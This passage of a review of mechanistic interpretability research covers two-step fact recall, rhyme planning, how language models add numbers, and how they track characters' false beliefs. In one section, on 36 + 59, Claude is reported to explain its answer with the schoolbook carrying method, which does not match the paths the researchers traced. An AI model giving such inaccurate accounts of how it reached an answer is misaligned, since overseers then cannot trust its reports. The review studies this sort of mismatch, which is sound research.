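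Models sometimes fail to combine two facts even when the prompt supplies both. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on as many as a trillion tokens, with a prompt of seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three stated that two people were born in the same year, and the last was a question whose answer required combining two of the others. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, although every model scored at least 99.1% on the one-step version. The best model reached about 50% when the prompt contained no unrelated text. These scores are well below the 94% in *ImplicitHop*, which suggests that the ability appears only with larger models or more training.

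Models may also answer questions about familiar facts through shortcuts or memorised combinations, so some researchers use invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) found a similar gap with questions such as when a person's friend was born. For a held-out group of people, the model could name the friend and give the friend's birthday, but it hardly ever answered the combined question.

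Internal analysis helps to explain why a model can know both facts and still fail to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in earlier studies, models often retrieved the intermediate answer correctly but didn't use it in later layers. A model's layers run in a fixed order, so the second fact has to be available after the layer that produces the intermediate answer. This may be why models combine facts more easily when the facts are in the prompt, where attention heads in any later layer can fetch them.

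Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that running a transformer's layers twice was not enough for two-step recall, which suggests that order is not the only problem. They used questions whose intermediate answer had never appeared in a two-step training example. An ordinary transformer and one that looped through its layers a second time both answered almost none of them. They then built three versions of the looped model that pass the intermediate answer to the second loop in the same form as an input word. Two of the three became almost perfect when trained only to predict the answer. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, these models improved and then got worse. They began to fail at the second step, although they could still recall both facts.

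These studies describe a failure in which the model represents the state but its answer doesn't depend on it. In that case, swapping out Texas would have no effect on the answer. A wrong answer alone isn't enough to distinguish this from a failure to find the state. The behavioural tests estimate how often the whole chain works, which the Dallas experiment doesn't do.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

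Claude 3.5 Haiku received the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes improvising, in which a model writes word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end, from planning, in which it selects the rhyming word first and chooses the earlier words to lead up to it.

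The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, when the model had not yet written any of that line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise. At the line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also fed into a group of features that promote comparisons, which helped produce "like" partway through the line.

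When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line rhymes, and the words before the rhyme changed to suit it. In another test, they suppressed the features for both candidate rhymes and added a "green" feature taken from a different poem. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break, the only place where the planning features were active.

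The researchers then injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare" instead, which suggests that the feature carries some of the animal's meaning as well as the word.

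As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, injection is weaker evidence of what the model normally does than suppression is. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model switched to its own second candidate and wrote a different line to fit it. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

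### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and say that even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas and rhyme experiments therefore show that two-step recall and planned rhymes can occur, but not how common they are.

The transcoder copies the model imperfectly, which is part of the difficulty. Its average reconstruction error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model without correcting the substitute's errors. They tested it on a selection of prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, and its top prediction matched the original's on 50% of them. Error nodes make the outputs match on a particular prompt, but nobody can read what these nodes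 represent. For one disguised request for malware, they made up almost all of the part of the graph that covered the disguised words, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

The graph also omits the steps that determine where the model attends, because it treats attention patterns as fixed. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to what followed "Aunt" before. The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text but not why the model attended to it. In a multiple-choice question, the graph can likewise miss how the model picked the right option.

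The substitute may also respond to changes differently from the original. One layer after an intervention, its effects on the two models point in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the mismatches grow over later layers. Several graphs might fit the same behaviour, as in the small XOR networks. The checks on Claude are much coarser than the graphs because the researchers usually change whole groups of features and use the layer where the effect is largest.

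Each graph covers a single prompt. In a 2025 joint account of circuit research, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from five organisations call these graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show the steps from Dallas to Austin without directly showing how models store facts. The researchers' groups had reproduced many of the original findings on smaller open models, though again they could not interpret some parts. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, add that the circuits for multi-step questions in Gemma 2 2B look similar to those in Claude, a far larger model.

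### Rhymes in other models

Planning has proved harder to generalise. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that the original evidence came from a few persuasive examples in one closed model, which outsiders can't examine. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations at the end of first lines for each rhyme, then scaled up the difference between the two averages and added it at a single token. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering.

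The words before the rhyme changed too. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When it was steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In another test, the researchers removed the first line and the final rhyming word, then asked each model to complete the second line again. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, occurring even in models with 1 billion parameters.

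Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if an internal state both causes a particular later word or concept and makes the model write words that prepare for it. They found such planning in Qwen-3 models on a simple task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and boosting them corrected many failures. Only the largest model they traced, with 14 billion parameters, reliably got "an" right.

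With couplets, the same models mostly failed the second half of the test. Steering changed the 14-billion-parameter model's rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the new wording didn't make the new rhyme any more likely than the original wording did. The circuits suggest that this is because the model improvises, retrieving the rhyming sound from the end of the first line when it is near the end of the second.

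Much of the disagreement arises from where Maar and colleagues steered the models. For each model, they used whichever position worked best, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. Changing the last word's activations can change the rhyme even if the model hasn't chosen an ending in advance, because the model attends to that word later.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the line break and the last word separately in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break switched the rhyme in up to 63% of completions, though the plausible range is 48% to 78% because they used only five pairs of prompts. In every other model, patching the line break had almost no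 effect, while patching the last word worked well. These included Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which therefore carry information about the rhyme at the line break but don't use it there.

In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Patching any one of them had no measurable effect, but patching the path through all five changed the rhyme in 57% of completions. This resembles Claude's use of the line break. But Ma and Rui changed only the rhyming sound, so their experiment doesn't show whether Gemma had already selected a particular word, as Claude had with "rabbit".

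## How language models add numbers

A person can add two numbers by working column by column and carrying, by rounding and then correcting, or by remembering the answer. Researchers have worked out in detail how one small network adds, and they partly understand how several language models do. The methods they have found differ from the column method taught in school.

### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which counting restarts from 0 after 112. For example, 100 + 30 gives 130 − 113 = 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got almost all the others right too.

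The model represents numbers as angles, much as a clock does. On a clock face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Adding these angles gives 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, so the sum lands on 2 o'clock without a separate step to start again after 12.

The network uses five circles at once. On each, the number $a$ sits at an angle of $360° \times k \times a / 113$, where $k$ is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. These values of $k$ are frequencies, since the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle more times when $k$ is higher. On the circle with $k = 14$, 100 is at about 140° and 30 is at about 258°. These angles add up to 398°, which is the same position as 38°, the angle for 17.

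The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them using the standard trigonometric identities:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

For 140° and 258°, the first identity gives (−0.77)(−0.21) − (0.64)(−0.98), or about 0.79, which is the cosine of 38°. The network then gives every possible answer $c$ a score that depends on how close it lies to the sum on each circle:

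$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the weight of circle $k$. At the right answer, every cosine is 1. A single circle would not be enough, because 17 and 25 are only 3° apart on the circle with $k = 14$. But they are almost opposite each other on the circle with $k = 35$. If all five circles had a weight of 1, the right answer, 17, would score 5, and 25 would score only about 1.4.

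To test this account, Nanda and colleagues split the network's output scores into waves of different frequencies and removed some of them. Removing any one of the five key frequencies made the predictions much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five reduced the prediction error by 70%. When they removed the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines from the MLP's activations, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. Few explanations of a network have passed tests this strict, which check both that the proposed parts are necessary and that the rest is not.

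The analysis also revealed learning that behavioural tests missed. The network memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the circles, but its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. That performance improved abruptly only when the network began to discard the memorised answers. Researchers call this late jump grokking. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in an image-generating model trained on modular addition.

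### Many small rules

Language models learn ordinary addition, which doesn't restart from 0 at 113, as a by-product of predicting text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. Using activation patching on Llama 3 8B, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic performance.

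Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. Given "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to properties of one number, such as being even. Each neuron slightly raises the logits of many numbers, and 158 ends up with the highest total without any single neuron having to pick it out. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern, although a 60% overlap between a neuron's strongest responses and the pattern counted as a match.

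Nikankin and colleagues then disabled all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on sums that fitted the heuristic, and by less on other sums. Disabling neurons from several heuristics that fitted a particular sum lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

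They also say the result may depend on how a model splits up numbers. The four models treat a number such as 226 as a single token, but the schoolbook method needs separate digits. Models that use a separate token for each digit might add differently.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came to a different conclusion after studying how models represent the numbers themselves. They gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. In all three, they could approximate the activations for a number $a$ with nine quantities:

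$$h_a \approx C\left[\,a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\right]$$

The matrix $C$ turns these quantities into a full activation vector, which has 4,096 entries in GPT-J. The first quantity places numbers along a line, and the others place them on circles. A point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces a helix. The circle with period 10 puts 6, 16 and 26 at the same point, so it encodes the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the line and the circle with period 100 encode the number's approximate size.

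Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations for that number with the helix's approximation of the right one. This raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. A general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect, so the result doesn't come from the formula being flexible enough to fit anything.

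In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as Nanda and colleagues' small network, but they couldn't isolate that step. The helix for the sum explained less of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour than of GPT-J's, and Llama may use other methods as well. Even small transformers trained on modular addition sometimes use an algorithm called "Pizza" instead of the "Clock" algorithm, which adds angles.

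Adding numbers with a line alone would require extreme precision, even though a line seems simpler than a helix. In GPT-J, the best-fitting line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the activations it was fitted to. Yet adding positions along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Circles with short periods help because they keep neighbouring numbers far apart.

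### One adder for numbers, months and hours

The two accounts are partly compatible, because one describes neurons and the other describes the vectors that neurons read and write. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be reading the circle with period 2, and a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be reading numerical size. The accounts disagree about whether the neurons together carry out a general procedure.

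In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) come closest to reconciling them. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though earlier work had found that it arranges the months in a circle, so it could have answered by going six steps round.

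They established this by copying the part of the activations that carries the answer from one prompt to another. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and such transfers worked about as often as the model normally answers questions about months correctly. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt produced 14, and never a month. Probes couldn't find the circle of months at the point in the network where the addition takes place; it appeared there only several layers later. The circle can also be found at the word "August", so looking only there would have suggested the wrong method.

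In one layer's MLP, 28 neurons do most of the adding. Disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the remainder when the sum is divided by its period. For 18 + 4, the period-5 group indicates a remainder of 2, which fits 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 and so on. The period-20 group also indicates 2, which leaves 2, 22, 42 and so on, and the groups with longer periods narrow these to 22.

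Each group of neurons provides one part of the ability to add. Two of the neurons, for example, handle parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues disabled only those two, the model assigned less probability to the right answer and more to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

Single neurons in this circuit respond to simple patterns, much as Nikankin and colleagues described, but groups of these neurons together compute a sum systematically. Feucht and colleagues explain only one layer, though, while Nikankin and colleagues' neurons came from 16, so this doesn't establish how the whole network adds. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how later layers convert 14 to February, where looser heuristics may matter more. Steering the circles towards a different sum also worked only when they amplified the signal to ten times its normal size, which suggests that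 other parts of the network contribute to the answer.

### 36 + 59, and what Claude says about it

Lindsey and colleagues used the circuit tracing method of Ameisen and colleagues to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In Queloz and Beckmann's summary, one path uses stored associations between sums and answers to estimate the total at about 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

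Neither path can produce the answer alone, but combined they give the right number even from a fairly poor estimate, as long as it is within 5 of the true sum. If the estimate is off by more than 5, the answer is wrong by 10 or a larger multiple of 10.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This method is correct but doesn't match the paths in the graph. A likely reason is that the model learned to describe addition from people's explanations but learned to add by getting better at predicting answers, and nothing in its training required its description to match its method. People also have limited access to their own mental arithmetic. Anthropic similarly notes in a post about this research that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

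A person who can explain how to carry digits in addition can usually do it too, so teachers reasonably treat a good explanation as evidence of the skill. Queloz and Beckmann warn against making the same inference about language models, which may use separate mechanisms to explain a task and to do it. In one case they cite, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but ended a line with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". It then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.

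### Do heuristics rule out understanding?

A teacher will conclude that a pupil who adds whenever the word "more" appears in a word problem doesn't understand the problems. One might say the same of a model that adds by estimating and checking last digits. On this view, understanding addition requires a grasp of the general rule, similar to what Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding, the highest of their three levels.

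Queloz and Beckmann (2026) think the comparison with the pupil is misleading. They call language models "polyphonic", like music with several independent voices, because their parallel mechanisms may complement, duplicate or drown out one another. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when "sound circuitry" produces the output. Circuitry is sound if its parts match the structure of the task by more than accident and it would reliably give right answers over a stated range of cases. The circuitry must also respond to the case at hand, apply to it correctly and determine the output. Several mechanisms can meet these conditions together even if none does so alone.

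They name two inferences that go wrong in such a system. One, the *localisation fallacy*, is to conclude that nothing sound is at work when a model performs a task without the sound circuit researchers have found for it. Another circuit may have taken over. In GPT-2, for example, twenty searches for a set of connections sufficient for a task found several sets with little overlap. So if Llama 3.1 8B answered a sum correctly while the 28 neurons were inactive, that alone wouldn't show that it was guessing.

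The *heuristic exclusion fallacy* is concluding that a model doesn't understand because its answer depends partly on a crude heuristic. Claude's estimate of 92 is crude, but combining it with the last digit gives the exact answer.

Both inferences are invalid, but avoiding them doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. Even if a heuristic may be part of a sound combination, someone still has to show that this particular combination is sound, and over what range.

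Queloz and Beckmann also argue that wrong answers are weak evidence against understanding, because a model can contain sound circuitry that fails to determine its output. The circuitry may stay inactive, or less reliable mechanisms may outweigh it. They cite an experiment on balancing parentheses in which strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. Circuitry may also receive a faulty input. They describe forthcoming work with a colleague that recovered an accurate street map from the activations of the Manhattan taxi model. The model made many of its illegal turns because it represented its own position on the map too weakly. Finally, a model that must answer at once may have too little computation to coordinate the circuitry it has.

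Because the polyphonic account allows so many reasons for failure, it could explain away almost any error. It becomes testable only when it predicts a particular kind of error.

### What the errors look like

Suppose a model gets 36 + 59 wrong. Different accounts of how it adds predict different mistakes:

- **A patchwork of rules with gaps.** If the model lacks a general method, it should fail mostly on sums that few of its heuristics cover. There is no particular reason for its wrong answers to end in 5.
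- **Complementary mechanisms.** If one part finds the last digit and another the size, an error in size should leave the last digit intact. The model should answer 85 or 105.
- **The schoolbook method, badly done.** A model that forgets to carry should answer 85, never 105. It should make such mistakes only when the last digits add up to 10 or more.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low did not make up a larger share of errors on sums that required carrying. These results fit the second prediction and count against the third. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace the pattern to the last stage of the computation, where the scores of possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 above or below the right answer also score highly. A general bias towards smaller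 numbers explains why answers that are too low are more common.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Llama 3 8B gets sums wrong because it lacks applicable heuristics, comparing 50 sums it got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more heuristics applied to the sums it got wrong, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support. Although the samples are small, the results suggest that the errors come from poor coordination among heuristics rather than missing ones.

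The opposing view is stronger for longer numbers. Someone who understands addition can add numbers of any length, but all this evidence comes from numbers short enough to be single tokens. GPT-J even represents numbers from 100 upwards differently from smaller ones. Queloz and Beckmann can reply that they attribute understanding only over a stated range, but then a model may understand two-digit addition without understanding addition in general. We also can't tell from errors of exactly 10 whether a model runs one general algorithm imprecisely or combines separate heuristics, since both would produce such errors.

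Questions about months more clearly separate the addition from the step that turns the sum into a month. Llama 3.1 8B answers 82% of them correctly when the interval is a year or less, and most of its errors come when the count passes December. Feucht and colleagues copied the internal result from month questions into addition prompts, including from questions that the model had answered wrongly. The addition prompt produced the correct sum in 63% of these transfers. For "twenty months after October", which the model got wrong, the result was 30, the correct sum of 20 and 10. The model had added correctly but failed to turn 30 into June. By Queloz and Beckmann's definition, it did not understand that question, because its sound addition didn't determine the answer.

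## False-belief tests and how models track who believes what

Anyone following a story has to distinguish where something is from where a character thinks it is. Psychologists test this ability with the false-belief test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner gave to children in the early 1980s. In their story, Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. When Maxi comes home, he should look in the blue cupboard, because he didn't see her move it. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) recount in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

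Psychologists usually take success on false-belief tests as evidence of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. Since 2023, researchers have disputed whether success is equally good evidence in language models.

### Small changes to the story

Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new false-belief tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman replied that small changes to such tasks made models fail. In one standard task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 often passed an original task but missed the difference in the altered one.

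James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with people on a wide range of theory-of-mind tests and found that the best models could match adults. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) report in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* that adults also failed some of the altered stories. A failure on an altered story therefore counts against a model only if people do better on the same story.

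Recent scores depend heavily on how researchers choose the stories. In 2025, Melanie Sclar and colleagues generated stories in which characters enter, leave, talk and move objects, and searched for ones that models get wrong. GPT-4o answered 9% of these correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered none correctly. Because the researchers selected for difficulty, these scores don't estimate accuracy on typical stories.

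Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used much simpler tests. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. Three open models with 7 billion parameters also solved the task, but three with 3 billion did not. One of the smaller models scored 87% overall, but it was partly repeating the last colour mentioned, since its accuracy was 28 points higher when the painter Carol saw had acted last.

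Using information about other people's knowledge may be harder for models than answering questions about it. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2026 study of Decrypto, a game in which players must consider what teammates and opponents know. The models did worse than both people and simple programs based on word similarity. The models in all these studies are older than the strongest models of late 2026, which may score higher.

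### When the question contains "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open models on 192 variants of 12 stories. In one story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study, either while Ed watches or without him seeing. The text then ends with "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the". The model's answer is whichever location it gives the higher probability. People had answered 83% of the false-belief versions correctly.

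With "thinks", the models did better when Ed had missed the move and worse when he had seen it, and with "goes to get" the pattern reversed. The table shows this for three sizes of OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public, so the researchers could check that the test stories weren't in the data. The table lists how often each model chose the original location, calculated from the published accuracies. That choice is right only if the character missed the move.

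| Model | Question | Chose original location, character missed the move | Chose original location, character saw the move | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | goes to get | 4% | 0% | 4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | thinks | 56% | 31% | 25 |
| OLMo 2 13B | goes to get | 54% | 10% | 44 |
| OLMo 2 13B | thinks | 94% | 81% | 13 |
| OLMo 2 32B | goes to get | 83% | 25% | 58 |
| OLMo 2 32B | thinks | 98% | 65% | 33 |

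The difference in the last column is a better measure of belief tracking than the false-belief score alone. On false-belief stories ending in "thinks", the 13B model scored 94%, above the human level, but it also chose the original location 81% of the time when the character had watched the move. Its answers with "goes to get" depended far more on what the character saw, although its false-belief score was only 54%. Judged by the difference, the 32B model does fairly well with either wording.

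Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that "thinks" implies a mistake, since a speaker who knew that Ed was right would more naturally say "knows". People's answers show a similar but weaker effect. To test this idea in OLMo 2 7B Instruct, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions, then added it to the model's activations on "goes to get" stories. This raised accuracy when the character had missed the move and lowered accuracy when the character had seen the move. Subtracting the difference had the opposite effects. So a word in the question can push the answer towards the original location whether or not the character saw the move.

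### How a model finds what a character believes

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how models answer simple questions about beliefs. They built a dataset called CausalToM, whose stories have two characters, two objects and two states. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model is told to answer "unknown" if the character has no way of knowing. Llama 3 70B Instruct, the main model they studied, answered 95% of these questions correctly.

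The central mechanism is what they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a marker, storing one beside a piece of information and carrying the other to the place where it will need that information. Attention heads match the copies and fetch what is stored there, much as a cloakroom attendant matches the two halves of a ticket. For the question about Carla, it works like this:

1. The model marks Bob as the first character and Carla as the second, and does the same for the containers and drinks. These ordering markers don't depend on the names.
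2. At the word "coffee", it stores the markers for the second character and second container alongside the marker for the second drink. This binds Carla, the cup and the coffee together.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their markers to the last token before the answer.
4. Attention heads match these copies with the ones stored at "coffee" and bring back the marker for the second drink. The last token now indicates which drink is the answer, but not yet the word for it.
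5. Further attention heads use this marker to find the second drink and fetch the word "coffee".

To test steps 4 and 5, the researchers paired this story with one that introduces Carla and her cup first and has her fill the cup with tea. They copied the activations at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time. When they did this after layer 56, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 pairs. Between layers 34 and 52, it consistently changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The account predicts this, because at those layers the copied activations mean "the first drink", and the first drink in the coffee story is beer. If the model had already fetched the word "tea" by those layers, it would have answered "tea".

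The researchers also swapped the markers on the characters and containers. This changed the answer to the other drink, but only if they froze the activations at the words for the drinks. Without the freeze, both copies of each marker changed together and still matched, so the answer stayed the same. When they measured the success of these swaps layer by layer, the effect appeared between layers 20 and 34.

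Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B showed the same pattern. But each container in CausalToM is filled only once, so Bob may not know what is in Carla's cup, but he never holds an outdated belief about it. The evidence on false beliefs comes from a smaller set of tests on BigToM, an existing dataset. In those tests, Llama 3 70B used similar steps at similar layers, although it stored the markers along different directions in its activations.

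### Who can see whom

Some CausalToM stories add the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions", so the model should now answer "coffee" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles these cases with a third lookback, in which it attaches a marker to the sentence about who can see whom, and later tokens use a copy of that marker to fetch information about the observed character. That information is probably the character's ordering marker, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to confirm this.

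Researchers copied a model's activations from stories where a character could see into stories where the character couldn't. If the copy worked, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Copying activations from only the sentence about seeing worked between layers 10 and 23, and copying them from only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when both sets were copied. This fits a mechanism that needs matching markers in both places.

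Steele and colleagues found the same dependence by changing the text. When they swapped which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5 7B changed its answer to match in 99% of cases. When the text stated a belief outright, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", adding a sentence about what Anna could see did not change the answer. The model therefore infers beliefs from visibility only when the text does not state them.

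They also looked for what separates belief from reality in texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched for a few directions at the colour words that, when swapped between prompts, would change the answer about Anna's belief. Swapping the same directions changed answers about reality 87% to 95% as effectively, so the directions carry a colour without determining whether it belongs to Anna's belief or to reality. A probe on the same words nevertheless separated belief from reality perfectly.

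The model's choice between belief and reality depends on other directions, which are found at the end of the question. When the researchers removed the belief directions from OLMo 2 7B, its accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to 0%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The model therefore relies on the belief directions in normal use.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

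Photographs, like beliefs, can be out of date, but they don't involve a mind. Sahin and colleagues used this difference to ask which parts of the mechanism are specific to minds. In one of their belief stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before its owner drives it to Juniper Lane. In the matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the question is where the truck is in the picture.

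They added a version in Python code. The command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list that keeps its old values when `a` changes, just as a photograph still shows a scene that has since changed. The command `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too.

Researchers patched each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5 14B Instruct in turn. One group in the middle layers mattered when a belief, photograph or list was out of date, and a later group retrieved the answer. Individual heads had similar effects across tasks on how the model tracked whether a record was out of date, with correlations of 0.76 between the belief and photograph tasks and 0.87 between the belief and code tasks.

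They then steered 22 of the middle-layer heads in the belief stories. A direction taken from photographs shifted the answer by 23.2 logits, slightly more than the 20.9 from a direction taken from the belief stories. A direction taken from code shifted it by 15.6. Transfer from the belief stories to the other tasks was weaker, and on code the belief direction had only 36% of the effect of the direction taken from code. The tasks share a mechanism but may not use it identically.

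People seem to differ here. A region of the brain near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues found no comparable mechanism for beliefs alone in the models, though they don't rule one out. Together with the other experiments, theirs suggests this division into component capabilities:

| Component capability | Specific to reasoning about minds? |
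|---|---|
| Marking the order of characters, objects and states | No, any story with several things to track needs it |
| Binding a character, an object and a state | No, the same kind of binding links objects to their properties |
| Retrieving the right state | No, similar heads do it for photographs, code and stories without a viewpoint |
| Detecting that a record is out of date | No, photographs and code use many of the same heads |
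| Choosing between a belief and reality | Probably not, since Steele and colleagues report a similar mechanism for fiction and counterfactuals |
| Working out what a character knows from what they could see | Possibly |

The last component is the best candidate for something specific to minds, but these studies lack a control to test this. One could replace the observing character with a security camera that covers only part of the room, and ask the model what the recording shows. If the same visibility markers controlled the answer, this component would not be specific to minds either.

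### Do different tasks share circuits?

If most of these components are general, tasks that involve tracking things in a story should use overlapping parts of a model. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, partly test this. They asked whether models separate formal ability, such as making verbs agree with subjects, from functional ability, such as reasoning or following a story, as brain research suggests people do.

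They studied five formal and five functional tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance, then measured how much two circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$ overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

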